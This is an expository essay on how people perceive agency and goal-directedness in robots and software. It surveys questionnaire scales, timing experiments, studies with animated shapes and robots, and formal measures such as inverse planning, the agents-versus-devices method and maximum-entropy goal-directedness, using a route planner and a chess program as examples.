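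Even the original capacities don't always form two groups. Wieringa and colleagues had 429 people rate a robot called George on 18 capacities based on the 2007 list. The analysis first produced three factors: experience, agency, and "emotion understanding and morality". When they limited it to two factors, they got an agency scale of five items and an experience scale of 13. The same items grouped together in a second experiment with 677 people. This is good evidence that the shorter agency scale is stable for this robot, but it is not quite the seven-capacity agency scale that Gray and colleagues had.

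These disagreements affect the survey by Ladak and colleagues, because its two questions, on plans and on self-control, fall into different groups in Weisman's scheme. Answers to the two were still closely related, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. Alpha measures how consistently people's answers to different items rise and fall together, and its maximum is 1. But the survey covered entities as different as a rock and an adult human, and across that range almost any two mental capacities will rise together. Planning and self-control might be less closely related among the AI systems alone.

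### The Perceived Agency scale

Researchers who study human-robot interaction often write their own questions. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 1,464 papers from two conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of the 889 papers that used questionnaires, 92 per cent used custom ones, meaning that the researchers had invented or altered the questions without validating the result. Saad and colleagues built an online database of 53 existing scales to make better questionnaires easier to find.

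J. Gregory Trafton of the US Naval Research Laboratory and three colleagues published a measure specifically of perceived agency in 2024. They hold that an observer perceives agency in something when the observer may assume that its actions come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings, and less from its surroundings. Frazier and colleagues, including Trafton, had earlier used a similar definition based on Dennett's work, and added that a robot with agency has not been programmed to behave in a specific way for a specific situation.

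The *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* in the HRI Scale Database has 13 items, plus an attention check about whether the entity has a face. The items fall fairly naturally into three groups, though this grouping is not part of the scale. The table paraphrases the items and gives invented answers for a chess program and for an imaginary household machine that can do almost any chore in almost any house, but only when someone presses a button to choose the chore.

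| Group | Item | Chess program | Household machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Acts with purpose | Yes | No |
| Goals | Has goals | Yes | No |
| Goals | Can create new goals | No | No |
| Goals | Wanted to perform these actions | Yes | No |
| Social behaviour | Can communicate with people | No | No |
| Social behaviour | Treats others as if they had a mind | No | No |
| Social behaviour | Can show emotions to people | No | No |
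| Social behaviour | Changes its behaviour according to how people treat it | No | No |
| Generality | Can adapt to different situations | No | Yes |
| Generality | Would do well in other environments | No | Yes |
| Generality | Can perform many types of task | No | Yes |
| Generality | Would do well as an actor in a local play | No | No |
| Generality | Would do well at planning, cooking and hosting a dinner party | No | No |
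| **Total** | | **3** | **3** |

Several of these answers are debatable. The dinner party, for example, requires social skill as well as breadth. But the two machines get the same total even though the chess program seems to have a goal and lacks scope, while the household machine has scope and lacks goals of its own. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low total whether a system lacks an essential ingredient or only breadth.

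The chess program loses points on generality too, however much it seems like an agent. A generous person might agree that it adapts to different situations, since no two games are alike, and might answer yes to every item about goals and social behaviour. But it can't do many different types of task, act in a play, host a dinner or do well in another environment, so it can score at most 9 out of 13. If a broader version scored higher, this would be weak support for the scope view, because the scale already counts breadth as part of agency.

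The database gives the scale a perfect rating of 13 out of 13. Among other things, its developers defined what they were measuring, had at least ten participants for every item in their initial set, reported how well each item fitted, and tested reliability and validity. Most questionnaires in the field fall well short of this standard. However, Trafton also helped create the database, and Saad and colleagues themselves advise against choosing a scale by its rating alone. The rating assesses how well researchers developed a scale and reported their work, so a scale with a perfect rating can still be unsuitable for comparing narrow planners with broad ones.

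### What a single score assumes

Adding up answers makes sense only if the items measure more or less the same thing. The Rasch model is a common way to check this, and researchers have used it to measure how human-like robots seem. Each item has a difficulty in the model, like an exam question. Most people who see any agency in a system will agree that it acts with purpose, but far fewer will agree that it could host a dinner party.

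In the version for yes-or-no answers, the probability of a yes is

*P* = e<sup>*t* − *b*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>*t* − *b*</sup>)

Here *t* is how much agency an observer sees in the system, and *b* is the difficulty of the item. When the two are equal, *P* is 0.5. With invented values of *b* = −2 for "acts with purpose" and *b* = 2 for the dinner party, the probability of a yes for a system at *t* = 0 is 0.88 on the easy item and 0.12 on the hard one. For a system at *t* = 2, the probabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.50.

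According to the model, once the total number of yes answers is known, knowing which items received them adds no information about *t*. For example, if an observer answers yes to exactly one of these two items, the odds that it was the easy one are e<sup>4</sup> to 1, or about 55 to 1, whatever the value of *t*.

This fails if the items' order of difficulty differs between systems. For the chess program in the table, "has goals" is easier to agree with than "can perform many types of task", but for the household machine it is harder. If observers regularly answered this way, no single set of difficulties could fit both machines.

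Researchers can detect such reversals by measuring how surprising each answer is. They square the difference between the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *P*, then divide by *P*(1 − *P*). When *P* is 0.12, a no gives about 0.14 and a yes gives about 7.3. If the model is right, these values should average about 1, and researchers often accept item averages of up to 1.5. An average well above that suggests that the item doesn't belong on the same scale as the other items.

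A good fit depends on which systems people judged, though. Among robots and human characters, those that seem to have more goals may usually be able to do more things too, so the items would keep their order and the model would fit. The order is most likely to change for narrow planners. A researcher who wants to know why a planner scores low should report the groups of items separately, or at least look at which items it failed.

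### Questionnaires with separate parts

*Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a 15-item scale that separates perceived robot autonomy into five components: sensing, planning, acting, pursuing goals, and doing so without outside control. Each component has three statements, which people rate from 1 to 7.

In a first test, 76 people played a game in which a robot collected resources for them. The robot either asked them which resource to collect next, asked permission to switch to a particular one, or announced its choice. The average autonomy ratings for these behaviors were 4.1, 4.4 and 4.9, respectively. Ratings for planning, acting and independence rose, but the analysis found no effect on sensing or goals. Sousa Silva and colleagues had expected ratings for goals to rise too and suggest that those items may not be sensitive enough. Another possibility is that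 people saw the robot as serving the same goal throughout, whoever chose the next resource.

Some components changed and others did not, so the 15 items may not all measure one thing, and their high alpha (0.93) is not a good reason to report only a total score. The scale is also at an early stage, and its developers have not yet tested whether the five components are statistically distinct.

The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* describes another division, by the researcher Jaime Banks, into morality and dependency. Dependency is how far a machine seems to rely on its programming or on human control. Many people would object on similar grounds to calling a route planner an agent, because it only does what its programmers and users tell it.

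Frazier and colleagues used a much shorter list of questions about one action instead of a system's general abilities. After watching a video of a robot, people rated whether it acted intentionally, was aware of what it was doing, chose to do it, wanted to do it and could have chosen otherwise. They also rated whether it was "just a tool". A system doesn't lose marks for being narrow, so a chess program could in principle get full marks. The list is therefore a fairer test of the scope view than the 13-item scale, although Frazier and colleagues based their main comparison on only three of the questions.

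### Choosing between explanations

Researchers can ask people to explain what a robot did instead of asking whether it has goals. In the InStance test, which Marchesi and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after Dennett's intentional stance, people see a short sequence of pictures of a robot and two captions. One caption might say that the robot is reaching for a ball because it wants to play, and the other that it is reaching because its camera has detected a round object. People move a slider towards whichever explanation they find more plausible.

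In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues (2025) made a short version for Cozmo, a small toy robot on tracks, with five scenes of three pictures each and a 100-point slider. People who had watched an experimenter operate Cozmo gave an average rating of 76, well towards the mechanical end. People who had seen it apparently act by itself, and look cheerful or disappointed after each turn of a game, gave an average of 47.

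The method is closer to Dennett's idea than a list of mental capacities is, because it concerns how people explain behaviour. But a single slider makes people choose between stances, whereas Dennett thought they could switch between them at will. Someone who finds both captions apt will leave the slider near the middle, and so will someone who finds neither convincing. An average of 47 could also come from two groups at opposite ends of the scale.

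Someone who prefers the mental caption may not believe the robot has a mind. Pascolini and colleagues mention earlier work by Fussell and others, in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then denied that it had a mind. Drivers do much the same when they say the route planner "thinks" there is a queue on the bridge.

### Timing an action and its effect

People can adjust their answers to a questionnaire to avoid sounding foolish, and may not know how they really see a machine. Instead of asking directly, researchers can measure temporal binding, the tendency to remember the gap between an action and its effect as shorter than it was. This happens when people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, and also when they watch somebody else press the key. Many researchers treat it as a sign that people perceive an agent producing an effect.

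Pascolini and colleagues measured binding by having people hold down a key for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. The real gap varied between half a second and a second and a half. The score was the judged length divided by the real length, so holding the key for 800 milliseconds after a 1,000-millisecond gap scored 0.8. Lower scores mean stronger binding. In their first experiment, 32 people judged the gap after pressing the key themselves, after watching the experimenter press it, after watching Cozmo press it, and between two tones from a computer. Binding was strongest for their own actions, then the experimenter's, then Cozmo's, and was weakest between the two tones. The average for Cozmo was misleading because some people compressed the gap about as much as they did for a human, while others judged it as accurately as they did between the tones.

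One objection is that binding may only require people to see that one event caused another, with no agent involved. The second experiment, with 112 people, gives some evidence against this. Everyone saw Cozmo press the key, but people who could see the experimenter operating the robot showed no more binding than they did for the tones, while people who had seen it apparently act by itself showed more. The comparison isn't perfect, because having the experimenter to look at as well as the robot may have distracted the first group while they judged the time.

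The same people also filled in the Mind Attribution Scale, a ten-item questionnaire. They rated statements, such as that Cozmo can do things on purpose, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). People who had seen Cozmo apparently act by itself gave it an average of 4.3, compared with 8.3 for the experimenter, so on average they leaned towards denying it a mind. This partly conflicts with the timing results, in which they still compressed the gap between Cozmo's action and the tone, though less than they did for a person.

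The direct measures also differed in how well they explained the timing. Seeing Cozmo apparently act by itself changed people's scores on the Mind Attribution Scale, on the slider, and on a task in which they named Cozmo's parts, where "face" counted as human and "screen" as mechanical. Pascolini and colleagues then tested whether these scores could explain why binding was stronger in one group, and only the slider scores could. They take this as evidence that the intentional stance is what matters. But the analysis was exploratory, and all three scores moved in the same direction. When several related measures are analysed together, the strongest can make the others look irrelevant even if they are not.

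Other indirect measures also have limitations. People's attention tends to follow a robot's gaze, much as it follows a person's, but a researcher can't use this to study a program without eyes. People also hesitate longer before hitting a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they have read a story about its preferences and experiences. But under Gray and colleagues' distinction, reluctance to harm something has more to do with experience than with agency.

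Temporal binding requires an action that people can see and an effect that follows at a definite moment. A robot pressing a key works well, but a route planner's search is invisible, and its effect is a line on a screen that the driver may or may not follow. For most software, researchers therefore still rely on what people say, and the answers will vary with whether the questions are about goals, social behaviour or breadth.

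## What makes people see an agent in shapes and robots

A questionnaire can show how strongly something seems like an agent, but not why. To find out why, psychologists change one thing that people see or believe, such as how a shape moves or who they think controls a robot, and check whether the impression changes.

### Three cardboard shapes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film by moving a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cardboard, slightly between exposures. The shapes move for about two and a half minutes in and around a rectangle that has a flap like a door. The triangles collide several times, the large one follows the disc inside the rectangle, and at the end the large triangle hits the walls until they break.

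Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 female students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men and a woman.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and the students largely agreed about the shapes' characters. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the rectangle to hide or get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel traced these judgements to particular movements. They thought the large triangle seemed strong more because it drove the small one backwards and kept hitting it after it had stopped moving than because of its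 size.

The shapes don't plan, have no model of themselves and have nothing at stake, so something can look like an agent without any of these. This counts against the missing-ingredient view as an explanation of the impression, though the view could still be right about what agency is. The observer-based view explains the impression better. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "chases" and "fight" to summarise the plot because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated, and Dennett later gave much the same reason for taking the intentional stance.

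The people who moved the cardboard did plan, though, and the shapes' paths reflect their plot. Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to 44 more students, which kept the shapes and paths but scrambled the plot. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more. But the students had to say what kind of person each shape was, which weakens this evidence.

### How direct a chase must be

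A hand-made film mixes many cues, so later researchers wrote programs to control the shapes. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* (Ji, Ward and Green, 2023) describes earlier work by Gao, Newman and Scholl, who showed people moving discs. On some trials, one disc (the "wolf") chased another (the "sheep"). People were best at finding the wolf when it always headed straight for the sheep. They did worse the further it strayed from that line, and when it alternated between chasing and moving at random.

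Ji and colleagues tested whether people could also spot a chaser that really intended to catch something. Research assistants played the sheep, and either a simple program or another assistant played the wolf. Then 81 students watched clips in which the sheep was green and the wolf was one of 20 identical white discs. By guessing, they would have found the wolf 5 per cent of the time. They found it 46 per cent of the time when the program played it, but only 27 per cent when a person did.

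In a second experiment, 42 students looked for wolves that each followed one of three programs. The sheep moved faster than the wolf and kept circling the edge of the screen. Ji and colleagues also simulated how often a wolf running each program would catch the sheep.

| How the wolf moves | Catches the sheep | How easily students found it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for where the sheep is now | 37.6% | Most easily |
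| Predicts the sheep's path and cuts it off | 84.9% | Less easily |
| Copies the sheep's moves, then heads for it when close | 99.4% | Least easily |

Only the wolf that cuts the sheep off predicts where the sheep will go, allowing for turns at walls. Yet students had more trouble finding this wolf than the one that always heads for the sheep's current position and usually misses. Ji and colleagues suggest that people look for a gap between wolf and sheep that keeps closing. Better planning can therefore make a goal harder to see, at least in a chase. But the students only had to find a wolf they knew was there, and once they had spotted the one that intercepts, they might have thought it was the cleverer agent.

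The other white discs were also chasing, almost all of them using the direct program to pursue targets that Ji and colleagues had made invisible. The students had to treat these discs as background. When Ji and colleagues made the real sheep invisible in a later experiment, people could not find the wolf. Another disc chased a mirror image of the sheep, so its movements matched the sheep's as closely as the wolf's did, but students picked it in only 0.55 per cent of their wrong answers.

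These discs ran the same kind of program, and whether one looked like a chaser depended on whether people could see its target. This supports the view that agency depends on how an observer explains behaviour. Supposing that a disc wants to catch something helps explain its movement only if the observer knows where that thing is.

### What babies expect of a moving circle

Even babies seem to explain movement by its goal. In a habituation study, researchers show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, then compare how long the infant looks at different new events. Longer looking suggests surprise. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method with an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. After the barrier was removed, infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped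 than if it went straight across, even though they had only ever seen it jump.

Gergely and colleagues conclude that 12-month-olds can identify a goal and judge whether an action is a rational way to reach it. Nine-month-olds can also interpret an animated shape this way, according to *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later report from the same research group.

According to the later report, babies probably don't begin by attributing wants or beliefs. It gives two answers to "Why did the chicken cross the road?" "To get to the other side" explains the action by its outcome, and "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state. On this account, children first explain actions by their outcomes and later extend these explanations to include mental states.

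The distinction helps explain how people see the route planner, which behaves much as the infants expected the circle to. It routes drivers around a closed road and returns to the direct way once the road opens. Drivers readily say that it changed the route to save time, which explains the change by its outcome, but they can say this without supposing that the software wanted anything. So efficient behaviour may be enough for people to see a goal, but not always an agent.

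What moves may also matter. The babies watched a circle travel to its goal, whereas a driver watches a dot that stands for their own car travel along a line on a map. The driver is therefore the obvious owner of the goal.

### Unpredictable machines and a roulette wheel

Some people in online discussions say that things look like agents when people fail to predict them. The psychologists Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues proposed and tested a related idea in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), that people see human qualities in animals and machines partly because of "effectance motivation", the desire to master one's environment. Waytz's chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* takes the term from the psychologist White, who used it in 1959 for a wish for control, predictability and understanding.

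In five studies, Waytz and colleagues strengthened this motive, partly by making nonhuman things seem less predictable, and people then attributed more human qualities to those things. Nicholas Epley, a coauthor, gives an example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. When your car starts, you think nothing of it, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind" and get angry at it.

The result supports part of the forum claim, since unpredictability did strengthen the impression. But Waytz and colleagues attribute this to people looking for a mind that would make sense of the unpredictable behaviour. This explanation is closer to Dennett's intentional stance than to the idea that agency is only a name for ignorance. It also suggests that unpredictability should matter most when people badly want to predict something, which drivers following a route seldom do.

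A game experiment shows more clearly that seeming random is not enough to make something look like an agent. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues, 2023), 41 men played 30 rounds against each of three opponents, described to them as a person in another room, a computer and a roulette wheel, but the same algorithm chose the moves for all three.

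In each round, each player either cooperated or defected. If both cooperated, each earned €2, and if both defected, each earned €1. If only one defected, the defector earned €3 and the other got nothing. The participant always moved first. If the participant cooperated, the algorithm cooperated 67 per cent of the time, and if the participant defected, it defected 90 per cent of the time.

The men rated the opponents' agency on a scale from 1 to 7. The supposed person averaged 4.64, the computer 3.20 and the roulette wheel 1.72. If people saw agency wherever they expected to fail at prediction, they would have rated the wheel much higher. The agency ratings also did not simply measure resemblance to a human, because the men rated the computer and the wheel almost equally human-like (2.98 and 2.95 out of 9) and almost equally incapable of feeling.

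The men also cooperated about 40 per cent more often with the person and with the computer than with the wheel. The payoffs help to explain this. If a wheel cooperates half the time whatever the player does, cooperating with it earns €1 a round on average and defecting earns €2, so defecting is better. Against an opponent that responds as the algorithm did, cooperating earns 0.67 × 2 = €1.34 on average, while defecting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = €1.20. Cooperating can earn more only when the opponent responds to the player's choice. The men apparently expected the computer to do this, though they were shown its picture with no explanation of how the computer worked.

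That expectation is not quite the same as seeing an agent, since a person could think of the computer as a mechanism that returns favours. The men also cooperated clearly more with the computer than with the wheel only if they had played the wheel immediately before the computer. Among those who had just played the human opponent, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The impression a machine makes may therefore depend on what people compare it with, and a route planner on a phone usually sits among other apps.

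All three opponents had the same two moves and the same rule for choosing between them, so differences in scope or mechanism can't explain the ratings. The ratings must have depended on what people believed about the opponents. But those beliefs were about what was producing the moves, so people may well judge by something like the missing-ingredient view, even when they are wrong about which ingredients are present.

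### Who controls the robot

Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, tested such a belief more directly. Eighty adults watched the same four-minute video of a humanoid robot, Robovie, helping a man called Matt design a Zen rock garden. Gary told half of them that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact by itself while an experimenter in a hidden room looked after the recording. The other half read that the hidden experimenter was controlling Robovie.

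On seven questions about agency, each scored from 0 to 6, Robovie averaged 2.95 when people thought it was acting by itself and 1.38 when they thought it was not. Matt's score hardly changed. The widest gap was on making plans and working towards a goal, where Robovie's average fell from 3.88 to 1.50. In Pascolini and colleagues' work with the toy robot Cozmo, people who could see somebody operating the robot also saw less agency in it.

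This is the best evidence here that people want behaviour to come from the system itself. But the robot's low score is partly a correct inference, because anyone who learns that a person is choosing a robot's words should conclude that the person is doing the planning. A supporter of the scope view could add that a remote-controlled robot represents and decides nothing, so describing the robot this way removed its scope as well as its independence.

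Even people who believed Robovie acted by itself gave its designer or programmer more credit for the garden ideas (3.98 out of 6) than they gave the robot (3.05). Drivers could likewise credit a route planner's cleverness to its makers, even though nobody thinks a hidden person is choosing the roads.

When Gary varied the source of Robovie's speech, movement and gaze separately among 240 adults, the source of the speech was what changed their judgments. Speech can also raise the perceived agency of an edible robot. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026) built a small robot out of gelatin, sugar and apple juice, drew eyes on it and made it sway by pumping air into it. In one video it holds a conversation, and in another it answers a person with baby-like sounds. All 1,094 participants watched both videos, and they rated the talking version much higher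 for agency and the babbling version higher for experience, the capacity to feel.

A computer played audio files through a speaker under the gelatin, which did no planning itself. As in the cardboard film, the impression came from behaviour that people had arranged in advance. The score also partly reflects the questions, as with Kismet, because communication usually counts towards agency.

People may also call a robot highly agentic after only seeing it move in front of them. In *Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024), 160 people sat before a screen that turned transparent for six seconds at a time. Behind it, either a human actor or the humanoid robot Pepper performed a short action, such as waving, jogging or pretending to drink. After each action, participants chose between "high" and "low" agency, and they chose "high" about as often for the robot as for the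 human.

The participants took longer to answer for the robot, though, which suggests that they were less sure. The questions also favored the robot, because Pekçetin and colleagues defined agency as "the ability to do", and a choice between two answers can't show whether the human seemed slightly or much more capable. Someone was operating Pepper from behind the scenes, but the participants had no reason to think about this while they watched it wave.

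### Robots that cheat and robots that queue

Studies of robots that break rules appear to contradict each other. In a study by Short and colleagues (2010), as summarised by Frazier and colleagues, people played rock-paper-scissors with a robot. When the robot cheated, players were more engaged with it and more inclined to attribute mental states to it.

Frazier and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a different setting. Each person watched a 30-second video of a robot on wheels that either followed or broke a social norm. The robot either joined the end of a queue or pushed in, or, in a lift, either kept its distance from somebody or stood too close. Among the 122 people whose answers they analysed, those who saw the robot follow the norm rated its action as more intentional (6.14 against 5.41 out of 7) and the robot as more aware of what it was doing (5.83 against 4.88). The two groups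 did not differ clearly on whether the robot wanted to do it (5.41 against 5.03).

One possible reason is that people rate a well-behaved robot higher on everything. Participants also trusted the polite robot more, both to do its job and to behave morally. But this would not explain why the cheating robot made such a strong impression in the earlier study.

*The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) may show how both results can be right. In the study, 664 Americans imagined looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area. A robot or a man calls out and offers them one, and in some versions also offers $10 for taking it. People don't expect a stranger to pay them to park, so the money breaks a norm by being too generous.

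People explained in their own words why the robot or the man made the offer, and then rated that robot or man. When a robot offered money, people were more likely to explain the offer by what the robot wanted or intended. When it offered only the space, they more often said that it was programmed to do so or was doing its job. But when the ratings of the robots and the man were combined, offering money lowered the average "intentionality" score from 4.44 to 4.14 out of 7.

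The drop is small, and the score combines ratings of how intentional, rational, intelligent and self-reliant something seems. Still, it shows that the same odd act can make people look for a motive and also make the robot seem less sensible. If Short and colleagues mainly detected people's search for a motive, and Frazier and colleagues' ratings mainly reflected how competent and deliberate the robot looked, the two findings don't contradict each other.

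The kind of rule a robot breaks could matter too. A player has an obvious reason to cheat, which is to win the game, whereas a robot that pushes into a queue might have a faulty sensor. In Frazier and colleagues' data, opinions about the rude robot varied more than opinions about the polite one, which fits this idea, as some viewers may have seen deliberate rudeness and others a malfunction. This remains a guess, because nobody seems to have compared a useful violation with a pointless one in the same experiment.

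Appearance mattered less than Lebrun and colleagues expected. Their five robots ranged from Jibo, which barely resembles a person, to an android copy of the man in the study. People explained the behavior of all five in mental terms about equally often, and much less often than they did the man's. Their choice of explanation depended more on whether "it is doing its job" was enough to explain the behavior. This strongly supports the observer-based view and suggests why people have so little reason to think about the motives of a route planner that works properly.

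### What a planner's users don't see

A route planner supplies some of the cues in these experiments. It avoids obstacles efficiently, works without a hidden operator and often speaks. But it only announces the next turn, whereas Robovie and the gelatin robot replied to people. The driver also sees no body pursuing a target, and the planner cannot cheat, jump a queue or make a suspiciously generous offer.

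A chess program lacks different cues from the route planner. It responds to every move, which the men in the game experiment seem to have expected of the computer but not of the roulette wheel. Its goal also conflicts with its opponent's. These cues may be why it seems more like an agent than the route planner does. But it usually has no body or voice, it can't break the rules, and much of its purpose is hard to see. A beginner may not notice that a quiet move prepares an attack, just as the students in Ji and colleagues' study often missed the wolf that was cutting off the sheep.

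These cues could explain much of why route planners give only a weak impression of agency, without any reference to scope. The triangle in Heider and Simmel's film and a disc that can only chase both have a tiny range of behaviour, yet people see purpose in them. A defender of the scope view can reply that viewers don't know how limited the triangle is. Someone who sees it as a jealous man assumes it could do the other things a jealous man might do, whereas people know that a route planner only plans routes.

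Few studies could settle whether breadth of ability makes people see an agent, because researchers seldom vary breadth alone. A robot that talks instead of babbling has more social skill as well as any added breadth, and a robot that acts by itself has more independence. In a cleaner test, researchers would show everyone the same video of a robot fetching a cup, tell half of them that it can only fetch cups and the other half that it can do most jobs around the house, and then ask everyone whether the robot wanted to fetch the cup.

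## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour and internal states

People's impressions of a machine change with its voice, its manners and what they have heard about who controls it. Some researchers have looked for calculations that avoid these influences by using only the system's recorded behaviour or its internal states. Most of these calculations measure goal-directedness rather than agency as a whole. They draw heavily on a theory of how people infer goals from movement.

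### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning goes the other way, inferring a system's goals by asking which ones would make its observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed this with Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | goal) × *P*(goal)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed before any actions were observed. To find *P*(actions | goal), the model computes a route to each possible goal and assumes that the mover usually, but not always, takes the best next step.

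Suppose a wall stands between a moving circle and two goals, A and B, which seem equally likely at first. A gap in the wall leads straight to B. Say, for illustration, that a circle heading for A would go around the wall 60 per cent of the time, and one heading for B only 10 per cent. If the circle goes around, the probability that its goal is A rises from 50 per cent to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. If the wall has no gap, the circle must go around to reach either goal, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

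People reason in much the same way. In the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched clips of a circle moving through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. When the circle ignored a gap that led to goal B, they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. Across 99 clips, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the predictions of a model in which the mover occasionally changes its goal. In a second experiment, people judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier moment, and the correlation was 0.95. In a third, 23 people predicted the circle's route from a new starting point, and their predictions correlated at 0.96 with those of a model that allowed for stops along the way.

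A much simpler rule, which assumes that the circle's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, did almost as well in the first two experiments, scoring 0.96 and 0.91. It scored only 0.54 in the third, where people had to use several earlier journeys to predict a new one. Observers may therefore need to reason about plans only when a path is indirect or they have to predict behaviour in a new situation. The simple rule would also explain why students found it easier to spot a disc that headed straight for its target than one that cut the target off.

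Inverse planning can't explain why people see an agent at all. Baker and colleagues told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, and their model assumes that the mover has a goal. If the model were applied to a falling stone, it would still infer the stone's most likely goal.

### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, then calculated whether its path was better explained with a goal or without one.

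If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which gives 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a step along a shortest path to it. Both explanations allow for mistakes. The method averages over all the rules to find *D*, the probability of the path if the triangle is a device, and over all the goals to find *A*, the probability if it is an agent. Starting from even odds,

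*P*(agent | path) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

The table gives −ln *D* and −ln *A* for four paths. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, and each extra point makes the path about 2.7 times less probable.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Over 900 to 1 for an agent |
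| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

Circling can be explained as a simple reaction to whatever is in front of the triangle, but not as an attempt to reach any of the balloons. The odds favour an agent more strongly for the clumsy path than for the direct one, because simple reactions are unlikely to lead the triangle to a distant balloon, and a long path provides more evidence than a short one. The odds measure how confident an observer should be that a goal is involved, not how well the system pursues it.

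Orseau and colleagues also discuss a thermostat and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the chosen temperature". AlphaGo includes a neural network that can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. By this test, the network strongly resembles an agent even though it doesn't plan.

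The answer depends on which explanations the observer includes. On one of its paths, the triangle first approaches the magenta balloon and then turns towards the green one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation is better (64.49 against 92.14, where lower is better). If agents can change goals, the agent explanation is much better (30.30). Orseau and colleagues accept this and therefore call their definition of agency relative.

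The route planner raises a similar difficulty. If any computer program can count as a device, so can a program that takes a goal and works out the best way to achieve it. Anything that looks like an agent can then also be described as a device, made up of this program plus the goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. Without such a penalty, "it searches for the quickest route" counts as a device description, and the method gives little reason to prefer "it wants the quickest route".

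### The maximum-entropy measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's decisions, compared with guessing at random. They represent the goal as a utility function, *U*, and then need to know how something pursuing that goal would behave. Assuming perfect play would exclude everyone who pursues a goal badly, so they consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, since anything less random would build in extra assumptions. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, this behaviour has the form

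*p*(*d*) = e<sup>β*U*(*d*)</sup> / Σ e<sup>β*U*(*d*′)</sup>

where *U*(*d*) is the expected utility of option *d* and the sum runs over all the options. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. The measure is

MEG = max E[Σ (ln *p*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*))]

Here *d* is the option the system chose and *n* is the number of options it had. The sum covers all its decisions, E is the average over its actual behaviour, and the maximum is at the value of β that best predicts this behaviour. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

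In one example, a mouse can go left or right and can see which side the cheese is on. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Calculation | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ln 1 − ln ½ | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ | 0.19 |
| Half the time | ln ½ − ln ½ | 0 |
| Never | ln 1 − ln ½ | 0.69 |

For the 80 per cent mouse, the best β is ln 2, which makes *p* 0.8 for the side with the cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the avoiding mouse's score negative.

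A chess program can score far higher than any of these mice. Suppose a model of a player who wants to win could narrow 40 legal moves to four, as in Dennett's estimate. If the model assigned those four equal probability, each move would add ln 40 − ln 4 = 2.3 nats, and a 40-move game would total about 92 nats. The score is exactly zero for an outcome that the program's moves cannot affect, such as tomorrow's weather.

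The route planner also scores well. Suppose it always recommends the quickest of 100 possible routes and the driver always follows its advice. Its score for each trip is ln 100 = 4.6 nats, more than six times that of the perfect mouse. The target has to include the destination the driver typed in, since otherwise it would seem to be the station one day and the airport the next. If drivers ignored the advice, it wouldn't affect their journeys, and the planner's score with short journeys as the target would be zero. A system's score can therefore depend on whether anyone acts on its output, even if the system itself stays the same.

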